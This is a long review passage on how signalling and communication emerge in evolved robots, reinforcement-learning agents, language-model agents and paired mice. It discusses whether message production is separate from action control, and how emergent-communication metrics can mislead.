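The early history of the same run helps explain why the two jobs overlap. By about generation 20, the robots drove straight ahead, which earned some points for distance but quickly separated the pair. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to stop or turn when something was close. When two met head-on, they got stuck, each repeatedly edging forward and backing off.

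Around generation 110, some robots began to back away after being close to their partner for a long time. The partner then had nothing left to avoid, so it drove forward again and ended up following. This worked only if the partner was a different type that did not back away, and two robots of the same type stayed stuck. Both types persisted until about generation 370.

Once some robots reliably backed away, others benefited from getting into a position to trigger that response. Robots began to circle and later to rotate on the spot, which made close encounters more likely. The behaviour took roughly another 1,000 generations to reach its final form.

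So the response existed before the signal. Quinn mentions a possible parallel in a water mite, whose males court by making vibrations that trigger the females' existing response to prey. At each stage of the robots' evolution, selection modified a steering system that already worked, and the signal never needed its own neurons.

### Coordination or communication

In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated the task with deliberately different robots, which had ten narrow-beam sensors and, instead of a neural network, five evolved rules that each linked a pattern of sensor readings to a movement. Over 30 runs, the most common and most successful strategy looked much like Quinn's, so the behaviour does not depend on the details of Quinn's network.

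Arranz and colleagues were less sure that the behavior of Quinn's robots counts as communication. A driver collecting a friend who isn't outside yet might keep circling the block to check for them, and the friend might come out after seeing the car go by. The two are coordinating, but the driver isn't circling to inform the friend. If the driver honks three times instead, the purpose of the honking is to bring the friend out. Arranz and colleagues suspect that the robots are more like the circling driver, with each robot relying on the other's habits.

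To count the shuffle as a signal, Arranz and colleagues wanted to see it become exaggerated over the generations because of its effect on the partner. They tried to encourage this by adding noise to the sensors, which should favour clearer signals, and by giving the robots one or two bits of memory. They ran 18 combinations of noise and memory 30 times each. In some runs with memory, the shuffle grew from one step each way to two just before the population reached perfect scores. But this was not a general trend, and those runs were not among the best on average. They concluded that the behaviour is at best a borderline case of signalling.

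Exaggeration would be good evidence that selection had shaped a signal, but a lack of exaggeration is weaker evidence that selection had not. Arranz and colleagues acknowledge that a shuffle that already works gains little from becoming bigger. Under the earlier definition, a movement is a signal if it owes its shape to its effect on a receiver. The movements of Quinn's robots seem to meet this condition, because the robots evolved ways of triggering their partner's retreat. But the evidence comes from one run, and Arranz and colleagues found that their own robots' strategy stayed essentially the same once it had appeared.

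For future work, they suggested a task in which agents have to communicate about something distant. Fox and Bullock (2022), in *Nectar of the Bots*, evolved agents for a task of this kind from earlier work by Campos and Froese. A signaller and a receiver move along a line. Only the signaller can sense where the target is, but it can't leave its end of the line. Each agent can tell whether the other is within 0.4 units. The pair's score depends only on how close the receiver gets to the target.

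In one of the best solutions, both agents first move towards the target until the signaller reaches its limit and the receiver gets out of range. Both then turn back. The signaller turns around again at a time that depends on the target's location, so the time at which the two regain contact also depends on that location. The receiver uses the timing of that contact to decide how far to go. The receiver finished within 0.05 units of the target in 99.2% of trials.

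This is much harder to dismiss as mere coordination, since the receiver learns where something is that it cannot sense. Yet both agents run on copies of the same three-neuron network, and a single neuron sets their movement:

$$\Delta x = 2(M - 0.5)\,V\,\Delta t$$

Here $M$ is that neuron's activation, between 0 and 1, and $V$ is the top speed. The same neurons produce the message when the agent is signalling and steer the agent to the target when it is receiving. Unambiguous communication can therefore develop without a separate communication subsystem, at least when the agent's only output is movement.

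### Robots with lights

Robots with a light don't have to signal with their wheels. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes experiments by a group in Lausanne in which teams of ten robots looked for food. The arena contained a food source and a poison source that both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see.

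Eleven inputs fed directly into three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its light, so 11 of the 33 connections affected only the light and the other 22 affected only the tracks. Because the designers had already separated producing signals from steering, these robots cannot show whether evolution would have done so. They are more useful for studying what shapes a signal once a robot can send one.

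In one experiment, a cue first shaped how robots responded to light. The robots switched their blue lights on and off at random. As they evolved to find food and stay there, they crowded around it, which made the area near the food the brightest. After generation 9, robots consistently headed towards blue light, although none had evolved to signal to the others.

When the use of the light could evolve too, the outcome depended on whether the robots were competing. Useful signals appeared in teams of identical robots that were selected as whole teams. In 12 of 20 populations, robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.33, but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing either the signal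 or the response alone would have broken the code, which is consistent with the argument from convention.

Unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to keep their lights off near food. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. These teams performed 4.7% worse when they could use lights. Mitri's closer analysis showed that the robots were withholding information instead of misleading one another. Their behavior had looked like deception because they lit up more away from food but still approached blue light.

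The robots never withheld all of the information, partly because selection for withholding it weakened as they withheld more. The less the light revealed, the less other robots responded to it, and the less a robot lost by leaving its light on. The robots also could not avoid gathering at the food. When Mitri lowered the mutation rate, individual robots lit up less often near food, but more of them were there, and their light revealed just as much. This fits the argument from credibility, since the remaining information came partly from the robots' presence at the food, which they could not avoid without giving up the food.

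Chance also affects which signals evolve. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, gave robots two colours of light and evolved 20 populations under identical conditions. In every population, robots emitted one colour while on the food. In nine populations, they also emitted the other colour while away from the food. Blocking that second signal reduced performance in those nine and made no difference in the other eleven.

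Populations with two signals scored lower on their own (0.168 against 0.196), but two-signal robots scored higher when Wischmann and colleagues mixed robots from different populations (0.140 against 0.111). The two groups had begun to diverge within ten generations. Because the same network and task can lead to such different signalling, one traced robot like Quinn's does not represent every way of solving a problem.

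### Shared neurons and a signal of their own

In *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, Marocco and Nolfi (2006) gave each robot a dedicated signal output and two internal neurons that could control both movement and signalling. These neurons connected to both wheels and the signal output, although the sensors also connected directly to all three. Four robots had to find two target areas and settle two in each. After 2,000 generations, the robots solved 67.5% of trials, compared with 36.7% for robots that evolved without being able to detect each other's signals.

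In the best of ten runs, advances in movement and signalling depended on each other. By generation 7, robots could stay in a target area by turning on the spot. This made it useful to attract others, because a robot that called from the area would still be there when they arrived. However, a calling robot changed its signal when it heard another robot nearby, and the new signal drove the other robot away.

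By generation 14, robots outside an area went almost silent when they heard a call from inside, which let the caller continue. By generation 20, two robots sharing an area produced a joint signal that discouraged a third from entering. Neither robot could directly sense that the area was full, but their exchange made this information available, and other robots evolved to avoid full areas.

Good communication could also mask the loss of another skill. Robots that could follow calls had less need to explore, and around generation 225 they lost the ability to explore and kept circling in one place. Performance dropped until exploration recovered a few generations later. These results show why the two skills would be difficult to evolve separately here, since an improvement in one often became useful only because of a change in the other. They don't show that the two internal neurons handled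 both skills; testing that would require ablating each one.

### Callers that depend on their own calls

Marocco and Nolfi's robots also received their own previous signal as an input, but Marocco and Nolfi did not test the robots without it. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, ran that test on agents inspired by monkeys that give alarm calls. Nunley says earlier minimal models lacked this self-hearing, overlooking Marocco and Nolfi's robots.

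Two agents move around a space of 16 cells, and each cell has one of two types of cover. A predator attacks every 150 time steps, and only one type of cover is safe. One agent, the sentinel, receives a warning that identifies the safe type. Its partner gets no warning and has to rely on the sentinel's calls. Both agents have the same network, and either can be the sentinel.

Each network has five inputs, five fully connected neurons and three outputs, two for movement and one for a call that is either on or off. Of the 83 evolved parameters, six affect only the call output, 12 affect only the movement outputs, and the other 65 belong to the inputs and neurons that serve both. Like the forager's network, which also has five neurons, each has few neurons it could devote to calling alone.

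The agent hears its own call on the same input as its partner's:

$$I_{\text{call}}(t) = c_{\text{self}}(t-1) + c_{\text{partner}}(t-1)$$

Each $c$ is 1 for a call and 0 for silence. An agent that receives an input of 1 cannot tell from the input alone which agent called. The agent's own call also feeds back into all five neurons, much as the output of a sixth neuron would.

Nunley ran evolution more than 2,000 times and scored each network on 20 trials using

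$$F = 0.9\,\min(f) + 0.1\,\text{mean}(f)$$

where $f$ is the proportion that survive in a trial. A network with perfect survival in 19 trials and 80% survival in the last scores only about 0.82. The 112 networks that reached a perfect score, about 5% of the total, are the ones Nunley analysed.

To classify them, Nunley held each agent's inputs constant and recorded when it called and how it moved, with and without self-hearing. Three strategies accounted for 81% of the agents:

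- Safety callers (44 agents, 39%) call once they have reached safe cover.
- Alarm indicators (25 agents, 22%) call whenever there is a threat and behave much the same if they cannot hear themselves.
- Self-regulatory callers (22 agents, 20%) also call during a threat, but they depend on hearing their own call.

Of the remaining 21, five called from safety and depended on hearing their own calls, four called only when in danger, and 12 had no steady pattern of calling.

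Nunley then put all the agents back into the full task and removed one source of sound at a time. With both sources intact, every group scored 1.0. The table shows average survival without them:

| Strategy | Without self-hearing | Without partner-hearing | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

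The strategies differ clearly in the first column. Losing the partner's calls harmed all three groups equally, so self-regulatory callers are not simply more fragile. They did worst of all when they heard nothing, which suggests that their calls both guide the partner and help the caller escape.

### Acting before calling and calling in order to act

Safety callers act first and then call. The sentinel moves until its cover matches the warning, and reaching safety changes its network's state so that it begins to call. Hearing its own call can add little because it has already escaped, but its partner can use the call to find safe cover.

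Self-regulatory callers use their own calls to help them escape. The warning triggers a call, which the agent hears one time step later, and the sound helps sustain the activity that drives its escape. Without that sound, the agent no longer moves differently in safe and unsafe cover. A call can influence an escape only if it begins before the escape ends, which explains why 47% of the agents that called during a threat depended on self-hearing, compared with 10% of those that called from safety. Alarm indicators call while they escape, but mostly don't need to hear their own calls to keep going.

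Nunley suggests that the call may serve as external memory for a network that has little memory of its own, much as people repeat a phone number aloud until they can dial it. But memory may not be the whole explanation, because in the tests with constant inputs the warning stayed on throughout and the agent had no need to remember it. The call may simply act as one more useful neuron for the network.

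Self-regulatory callers fail the test for a communication subsystem because cutting off their own calls also ruins their escape. Safety callers come closer to passing, since they can still escape without hearing themselves. Nobody has tested whether safety callers would still call if the neurons that steer were damaged. Nunley removed sounds rather than neurons, so the results show how much acting depends on calling but not which neurons are responsible for each.

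The shared input also makes the results harder to interpret. Removing an agent's own call takes away information about what it is doing, but it also reduces the overall sound level below what its network evolved with. A better control would replace the call with one the same agent made during a different attack.

### What larger networks do with an echo

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, used this kind of control with agents that had much more memory. Their agents learned by reinforcement instead of evolving, and each had 128 recurrent units. Each agent had one of three private states, which it could see only at the first of ten steps. At every step it had to choose one action based on its own state and another based on its partner's, so both agents had to send messages.

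Some agents also received an echo of their previous message, which was replaced by a random one a quarter of the time. Agents without the echo communicated almost as well. Messages improved the average accuracy of the two actions by 0.283 without the echo and 0.288 with it. In both groups, a simple classifier could also identify an agent's own state from its units with perfect accuracy at every step. Agents with enough memory therefore didn't need the echo to keep track of their own state.

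This is compatible with Nunley's suggestion that self-hearing matters most in small networks. But Wu and Xiao trained new agents without self-hearing, whereas Nunley removed it only from agents that had already evolved with it. Nunley's experiment therefore cannot show whether the same small networks would have found another way to escape if they had evolved without self-hearing.

When an echo was available, Wu and Xiao's agents used it to check their messages. If the echo was wrong, the sender became 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, while the receiver's behaviour barely changed. In a separate test that forced an error, a true echo raised the sender's probability of speaking by 23.1 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for agents trained with an echo of their own message from a different episode. The agents with a true echo were therefore responding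 to what had happened to their current message, not just to having an extra input.

The checking helped their partners. After a forced error, the sender's next message raised the partner's accuracy about the sender's state by 7.9 percentage points, compared with a substitute message from another episode. The experiments show that an agent can communicate without hearing itself, but self-hearing supports communication in these agents and movement in Nunley's self-regulatory callers.

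Agents trained without an echo lost the checking but communicated almost as well, so communication does not depend on the checking. This does not show that either one is a separate part of the network. Wu and Xiao built a separate message output into their agents, but it takes its input from the same 128 units as the two action outputs, and they did not ablate those units to see which supported messages and which supported actions.

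Another experiment comes close to testing control independence. In some episodes, Wu and Xiao changed an agent's private state partway through, which also changed which actions earned a reward. The change made the agent about 52 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. In cases where the echo was also wrong and the old and new messages could be told apart, the agent almost always sent the message that suited its new state. The agents' messages therefore depended on what the task currently required.

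## Learning agents whose messages leaked from their action network

Wu and Xiao's agents used the same 128 units to choose both their messages and their actions. In such a network, a message can reveal what the agent is about to do even if the other agent has no use for the information. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose messages looked like announcements of their next actions. The messages the agents sent still predicted those actions when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message before it reached the other agent.

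Many researchers at the time would have counted such messages as communication. Lowe and colleagues surveyed the measures then in use and found that most tested for positive signalling. Only one was meant to detect positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does.

### A game with an optional channel

The agents play games in which a payoff table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions and four symbols to send. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time. The larger versions have four actions and six symbols, or eight actions and ten symbols. The agents' interests only partly overlap, and sending a message doesn't change the payoffs.

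The agents never learned to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, both defected. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for each round. This makes the other agent's action harder to predict, so an announcement should be more useful.

Each agent runs on a small network whose two main layers serve every purpose. Separate heads for messages and actions read from the last of these, as in Cope and McBurney's agents. If $h$ is the activity of that layer, and $W_a$ and $W_m$ are the weights of the action and message heads, then

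$$h = f(o, m_{in}), \qquad a \sim \text{softmax}(W_a h), \qquad m_{out} \sim \text{softmax}(W_m h)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. A third head estimates the expected reward, which helps with training. The agent runs these steps once to choose its message and again to choose its action, using the messages it has received by then.

### Messages that predicted actions

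Lowe and colleagues relied mainly on speaker consistency, a measure that Natasha Jaques and colleagues had proposed. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action:

$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the fraction of rounds in which the agent sends $m$ and then does $a$. The score is zero if knowing the message doesn't help to predict the action. Take an agent with two messages and two actions that occur together this often:

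| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Message B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each message and each action occurs half the time, so unrelated messages would put 0.25 in every cell. The score is therefore

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.19$$

Someone who knew the code could guess this agent's action correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%. A message that always revealed the action would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

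The agents in the smallest game scored 0.202, so their messages were about as informative as those in the example. Messages chosen at random scored 0.001. This suggested that the agents had learned to tell each other what they were going to do.

Lowe and colleagues then trained more agents under changed conditions. In one, each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner sent, so no message could affect anything. In another, the message head kept its random starting weights throughout training. In a third, messages came from a separate network.

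| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message head untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference, and even an untrained head produced messages that predicted actions. Only a separate network removed most of this effect. The agents' rewards barely changed across the four conditions, ranging from 1.39 to 1.43 in the smallest game.

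The separate network lowered the score in the middle game only to 0.124. A correlation can arise even without shared layers, because both networks take the same payoffs as input. A message that happens to depend on those payoffs will also tend to correlate with the action they favour.

The pattern also held when the agents played repeatedly and could remember the last five rounds. In the smallest game, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal training, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with a separate network.

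### How the action gets into the message

The action head scores each action with a weighted sum of the activity in the last shared layer. Weighted sums can only separate patterns of activity with straight boundaries. Training therefore has to arrange the shared activity so that games calling for different actions fall on different sides of a boundary. The message head also takes weighted sums of this activity. Unless its boundaries happen to be unrelated to that arrangement, some messages will be more common before one action than before another.

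A layer with two units is enough to show this. Let its activity be $(1, 0)$ whenever the agent is going to take action 1 and $(0, 1)$ whenever it is going to take action 2. Now attach a message head with random weights, which happen to put message A ahead of message B by

$$0.8\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

Before action 1, message A scores 0.8 higher than the other message, so softmax gives it a probability of 69%. Before action 2, it scores 0.5 lower, and its probability is 38%. Speaker consistency is already about 0.05, although the head is untrained. It would be zero only if the two weights were equal.

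Lowe and colleagues plotted the activity of the last shared layer for 100 random games and found that it was grouped by action. The last layer of the separate message network showed no such grouping.

A leaked message of this kind is a cue rather than a signal, because learning did not shape it for its effect on a receiver. In the scrambled games, learning could not have done so, because the messages had no effect on the receiver.

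High speaker consistency can therefore be a sign that messages are entangled with the control of action, which is nearly the opposite of what a communication subsystem requires. The designers built in the message head, so cutting it off would not show that the agents had developed such a subsystem, even though it would silence them without affecting their actions and could look like half of a double dissociation. Giving messages their own network did not create a communication subsystem either, since the agents earned no more reward with it and their messages predicted even less.

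### Whether the receiver listened

To find out whether a message affects the receiver, researchers have to change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently. Comparing messages with the receiver's actions over many games can miss an effect. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and a receiver always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. The receiver's actions therefore look unrelated to the messages over many games, even though they may depend completely on the message in any one game.

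Lowe and colleagues' own measure, the causal influence of communication, therefore takes one game at a time. They keep the payoffs fixed, give the receiver each possible message in turn and record how likely it is to take each action. They then weight each message by how likely the sender is to send it:

$$p(a,m) = \pi_{\text{receiver}}(a \mid o, m)\;\pi_{\text{sender}}(m)$$

The influence in that game is the mutual information calculated from these probabilities, and the final score is the average over 1,000 games.

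By this formula, messages that change nothing should score zero, but the reported scores have a floor equal to the logarithm of the number of messages. Averaging over messages at a step where the formula sums over them would produce exactly this offset, though Lowe and colleagues don't explain it. The messages' influence is the amount by which a score exceeds the floor.

| Actions | Floor | Average score | Above the floor | Games within 2% of the floor |
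|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\ln 4 = 1.386$ | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | $\ln 6 = 1.792$ | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | $\ln 10 = 2.303$ | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The receivers ignored nearly all of the messages. They could do this without losing much because both agents saw both sets of payoffs, so the receiver could work out most of the information in the messages without them. When Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an opponent's action, leaving out the opponent's message hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

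The receivers' weights on message inputs were about as large as their weights on payoff inputs, so a researcher who looked only at the weights might have concluded that messages mattered as much as payoffs.

These games give agents nothing private to report, so they are a poor test of whether agents with shared layers can communicate. Lowe and colleagues warn that the problem could arise wherever the action and message outputs share features, as they often do, but they don't claim that it is common.

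### Agents with something to tell each other

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a foraging game in which agents do have something to report. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid containing two items. Each sees only the cells next to it and can discover the score of only one item. To succeed, both have to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They can't see each other, but each can send one of four symbols at every step.

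As in Lowe and colleagues' agents, the message and action heads take their input from a shared network, here an LSTM (a type of network with memory). Separate small encoders process the agent's surroundings, its position and the latest message before they reach the LSTM.

The agents succeeded more than 95% of the time. Some of that success could have come from guessing, since an agent that sees a very high or very low score can be fairly sure which item to choose. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues therefore tested the agents with two high-scoring items. Agents that could send messages succeeded in 85% of these games, compared with 40% for agents that had learned without a channel. Agents that couldn't send messages but could see each other reached 60%, apparently by watching how their partner moved. This is similar to the evolved robots that signalled with their wheels.

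Training fresh agents without a channel is a fairer comparison than switching off the channel in agents trained with one. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Lowe and colleagues point out, so a drop in performance after the channel is switched off might not mean that the messages contained anything useful.

Simple classifiers could also recover an item's position and score from the messages more often than chance. In a second game, two items appeared one after the other while the agents stood still, and the agents later had to collect them in the same order. The agents could exchange messages only when next to each other, and these messages revealed when and where the items had appeared. The agents must have kept this information in the same memory they used to decide where to go.

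Shared layers therefore don't prevent real communication. They may even help in this game, because an agent needs an item's score both to choose its own route and to inform its partner. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did not ablate the LSTM, so its units may or may not have specialized.

### Sending one code and reading another

Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of games. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%.

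The likely reason is that each agent had learned to send one code and read another. For example, agent 1 might send symbol 2 when its item has a high score, while agent 2 sends symbol 0. Agent 1 learns that an incoming 0 means "high", but it never receives its own symbol 2 in training, so it doesn't learn what a 2 from another agent would mean. The design allows this because an agent looks up incoming symbols in a table that isn't connected to its message head.

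Having an identical partner doesn't by itself make agents fail. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded with their own copies 94.4% of the time. Agents trained in pairs succeeded with theirs 96.8% of the time if they had sometimes played with copies of themselves during training.

In a third experiment, 15 agents formed a ring, and each trained only with its two neighbours. An agent that did not also practise with copies of itself could send messages more like those of a distant agent than those of the neighbour it understood.

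So one network can learn to produce and interpret signals as two separate skills, even though both pass through the same memory. An agent that used a single store of meanings for both would have understood a copy of itself. The results from groups of three also bear on the argument from convention. An agent with several partners has to interpret signals from several senders and be understood by several receivers, which pushes the group towards one code. Testing whether the agents also protect this code from other learning, as the argument predicts, would take a different experiment.

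### A shared code on top of private representations

In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreeing on words also makes two agents represent the world in the same way. Their agents don't choose actions, so the experiment can't show whether communication is separate from control.

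Two agents respond to the same emotional events. Each gets data on facial expressions and voices from recordings of actors, plus a simulated bodily state, and compresses all of this into an internal representation $z$. It also sorts the events into categories, each with its own sign. One agent then proposes its sign $w'$ for an event, and the other compares it with its current sign $w$. It accepts the proposal with probability

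$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P(z \mid w')}{P(z \mid w)}\right)$$

If the listener's representation is a third as probable under the new sign as under the listener's own, the listener accepts the new sign one time in three. The agents take turns and update their categories as they go.

Communication raised the agreement between the two agents' signs from 0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The similarity between their internal representations changed only from 0.18 to 0.22, which is within the noise. Agents that had to accept every proposal reached an agreement of only 0.22, and their categories matched the actors' intended emotions less well than those of agents that never communicated.

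The agents seem to share only labels, while their underlying representations stay private. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to their design. A choice among nine signs can carry at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, whereas an agent receives about 25,000 numbers for each event. With such a narrow channel, one would expect the labels to change much more than the underlying representations.

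The similarity score also compares the two agents with each other, not each agent with its earlier self, so both could have changed their representations without becoming more alike. The result shows that agents can share a code without sharing much else, as a separate encoder would require, but not that they would develop such an encoder if nobody had built the labels in as a separate layer.

### Passing internal states directly

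Some systems of language-model agents communicate without symbols. A language model stores its internal activity as it works through a problem, and the designers of these systems copy the sender's stored activity into the receiver. The whole message is therefore the kind of internal activity that leaked by accident into the messages of Lowe and colleagues' agents. It will contain a lot of information about the sender, but the receiver may not use any of it.

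Zhang and Emu (2027) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, released in July 2026, using Lowe and colleagues' distinction between signalling and listening. They gave a receiver a problem with either no message, the sender's message about that problem, the sender's message about a different problem, or a message the receiver had generated itself with the same amount of computation.

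If $U$ is the receiver's accuracy, the benefit of the real message splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, even one about the wrong problem. The second is the effect of what the message contains about the right problem. Zhang and Emu ran the test on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems, and MATH-500 is a harder set.

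| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Total | Any message | Content about this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the message helped, but the mere presence of a message did about as much harm, so the channel had almost no net effect. In the last row, most of the large gain from the channel remained when the message was about another problem.

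Even useful content doesn't always have to come from a second agent. With the smaller model on GSM8K, the sender's message did slightly worse than one the receiver generated for itself, though the difference could be chance. With the larger model on MATH-500, the sender's message did 10 points better than the receiver's own. That equals the total gain in the table, so the receiver's own message about the right problem did no better than no message, while the sender's message about a wrong problem added 8 points. This is hard to explain and may be noise, since there were only 40 problems and one run of each.

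The other samples are also small, at 60 to 100 problems each, and several of the estimates could be zero. The method is more convincing than any single number in the table. It also shows why positive listening isn't enough to establish useful communication, since some messages strongly changed the receiver's first word without making its answers more accurate.

### Cheap talk when interests conflict

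Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that receivers have reason to start ignoring such messages when interests conflict. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates with a channel that learning agents ignore.

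*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied pairs of agents that had to divide a pool of items without knowing how much the other valued each one. Selfish agents did no better when they could exchange arbitrary symbols, obtaining 75% of the best possible joint reward with symbols and 77% without communication. Agents that shared their rewards obtained 99% with symbols and 95% without.

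The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, although their messages and offers came from the same hidden state. A shared hidden state therefore doesn't always produce a visible leak. But in the tests, agents always sent their most probable symbol, which can hide smaller differences in the symbol probabilities.

Newer work suggests that conflict doesn't always end in babbling. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns by trial and error and a receiver that always responds in the best way to the sender's current code. The sender sees a number $x$, and the receiver chooses a number $y$. Their payoffs are

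$$U_{\text{sender}} = -(y - x - b)^2, \qquad U_{\text{receiver}} = -(y - x)^2$$

When $b$ is zero, both agents want $y$ to equal $x$. Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 possible values of $x$, any code the sender settles on achieves at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty, even if the sender starts out with messages that carry no information about $x$.

When $b$ is positive, the sender does best if the receiver chooses a $y$ higher than $x$. If $b$ is 0.1 and $x$ is 0.5, the sender does best when the receiver chooses 0.6, so it learns to send the message that currently stands for 0.6. The receiver then learns to respond to that message with a lower $y$, and the sender has to exaggerate again. Calvano and colleagues proved that such a code never settles once $b$ exceeds a small threshold. In their simulations, the changing code still conveyed more information than the best stable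 code in the standard theory, and both agents did better.

This sender's code has almost no control independence, because each change in what a message means depends on what the sender currently gains from that change. But the sender is only a table of estimated payoffs that does nothing except send messages, so it has no other abilities for communication to be separate from.

Language models seem to benefit more from cheap talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), talking raised the agents' joint efficiency in competitive negotiations from 18.0% to 63.2%. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let small language models exchange one sentence before each round of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages, and their average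 payoffs rose in every game.

These models had learned a human language before they played, whereas Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had to invent a code with a partner whose interests differed from theirs. Neither agent had much to gain from being the first to use the code honestly.

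## Neural activity tied to a partner in mice and trained agents

Cao and colleagues' selfish agents barely used their communication channel. Agents without a channel can still affect each other through their actions, and some of the activity inside each agent will then rise and fall with the other's. If only one group of neurons carried this activity, and did nothing else, that group might be the beginnings of a communication subsystem. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, looked for such activity in pairs of mice and pairs of simulated agents, then removed it from some of the agents.

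### Splitting each mouse's activity in two

Each mouse wore a miniature microscope that recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. The neurons carried a protein that glows when they are active. In some pairs of mice the protein was in excitatory neurons, which make up most of the cortex, and in others it was in inhibitory neurons. The two mice in each pair had not met before. They spent 10 minutes on either side of a solid divider and then 20 minutes together.

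Let $X$ be a table of one mouse's activity, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, and let $Y$ be the same for its partner. Zhang and colleagues put every neuron on the same scale and computed how each neuron in one mouse covaried with each neuron in the other. They then broke the result down as

$$XY^{T} = W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^{T}$$

Each column of $W_X$ is a weighted mixture of the first mouse's neurons, and the matching column of $W_Y$ is a weighted mixture of the second's. The pairs of mixtures are ordered from strongest to weakest covariance, and $\Delta$ lists the strengths. To find out which pairs covaried more than expected by chance, the researchers shifted one mouse's recording relative to the other's by 10,000 random delays. They called the mixtures that passed this test the "shared" subspace and everything left over the "unique" subspace.

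This procedure can give a clean split even when every neuron does both jobs. Suppose a mouse has two neurons, and both respond to something shared with the partner ($s$) and something private ($p$):

$$A = s + p, \qquad B = s - p$$

The sum $A+B$ contains only $s$, and the difference $A-B$ contains only $p$. The method would therefore find one shared and one unique dimension, even though both neurons contribute equally to each. Finding out whether different neurons carry the two kinds of activity requires a separate test.

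### Thirty per cent and five per cent

| | Inhibitory neurons | Excitatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 3,331 | 9,006 |
| Pairs of mice | 14 | 13 |
| Neurons that responded during social interaction | 45% | 10% |
| Variance in the shared subspace | about 30% | about 5% |
| The same, using estimated spikes | about 28% | about 2% |

Inhibitory neurons still had the larger shared subspace when Zhang and colleagues compared equal numbers of each type of neuron. With the divider in place, neither type had any significant shared dimensions.

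Largely different neurons dominated the top shared dimension and the top unique one. This rules out anything like the two-neuron example, but it is weaker evidence for dedicated neurons than it sounds. A neuron counted as important to a dimension if its weight was more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the weights in the two dimensions were independent and normally distributed, about 13% of neurons would pass in each and fewer than 2% would pass in both, so the two lists would barely overlap even without dedicated neurons. Largely different neurons also dominated the first and second shared dimensions, so the pattern isn't specific to the difference between shared and unique dimensions.

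Coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in the mice's behaviour, and the shared activity also followed things the partner did independently. This suggests that the shared activity doesn't simply reflect two mice moving in step. The unique activity mainly followed the mouse's own behaviour. This difference is partly a result of the method. The partner's brain also tracks the partner's movements, so a neuron in one mouse that follows the other mouse will tend to covary with the other's brain activity and be classed as shared.

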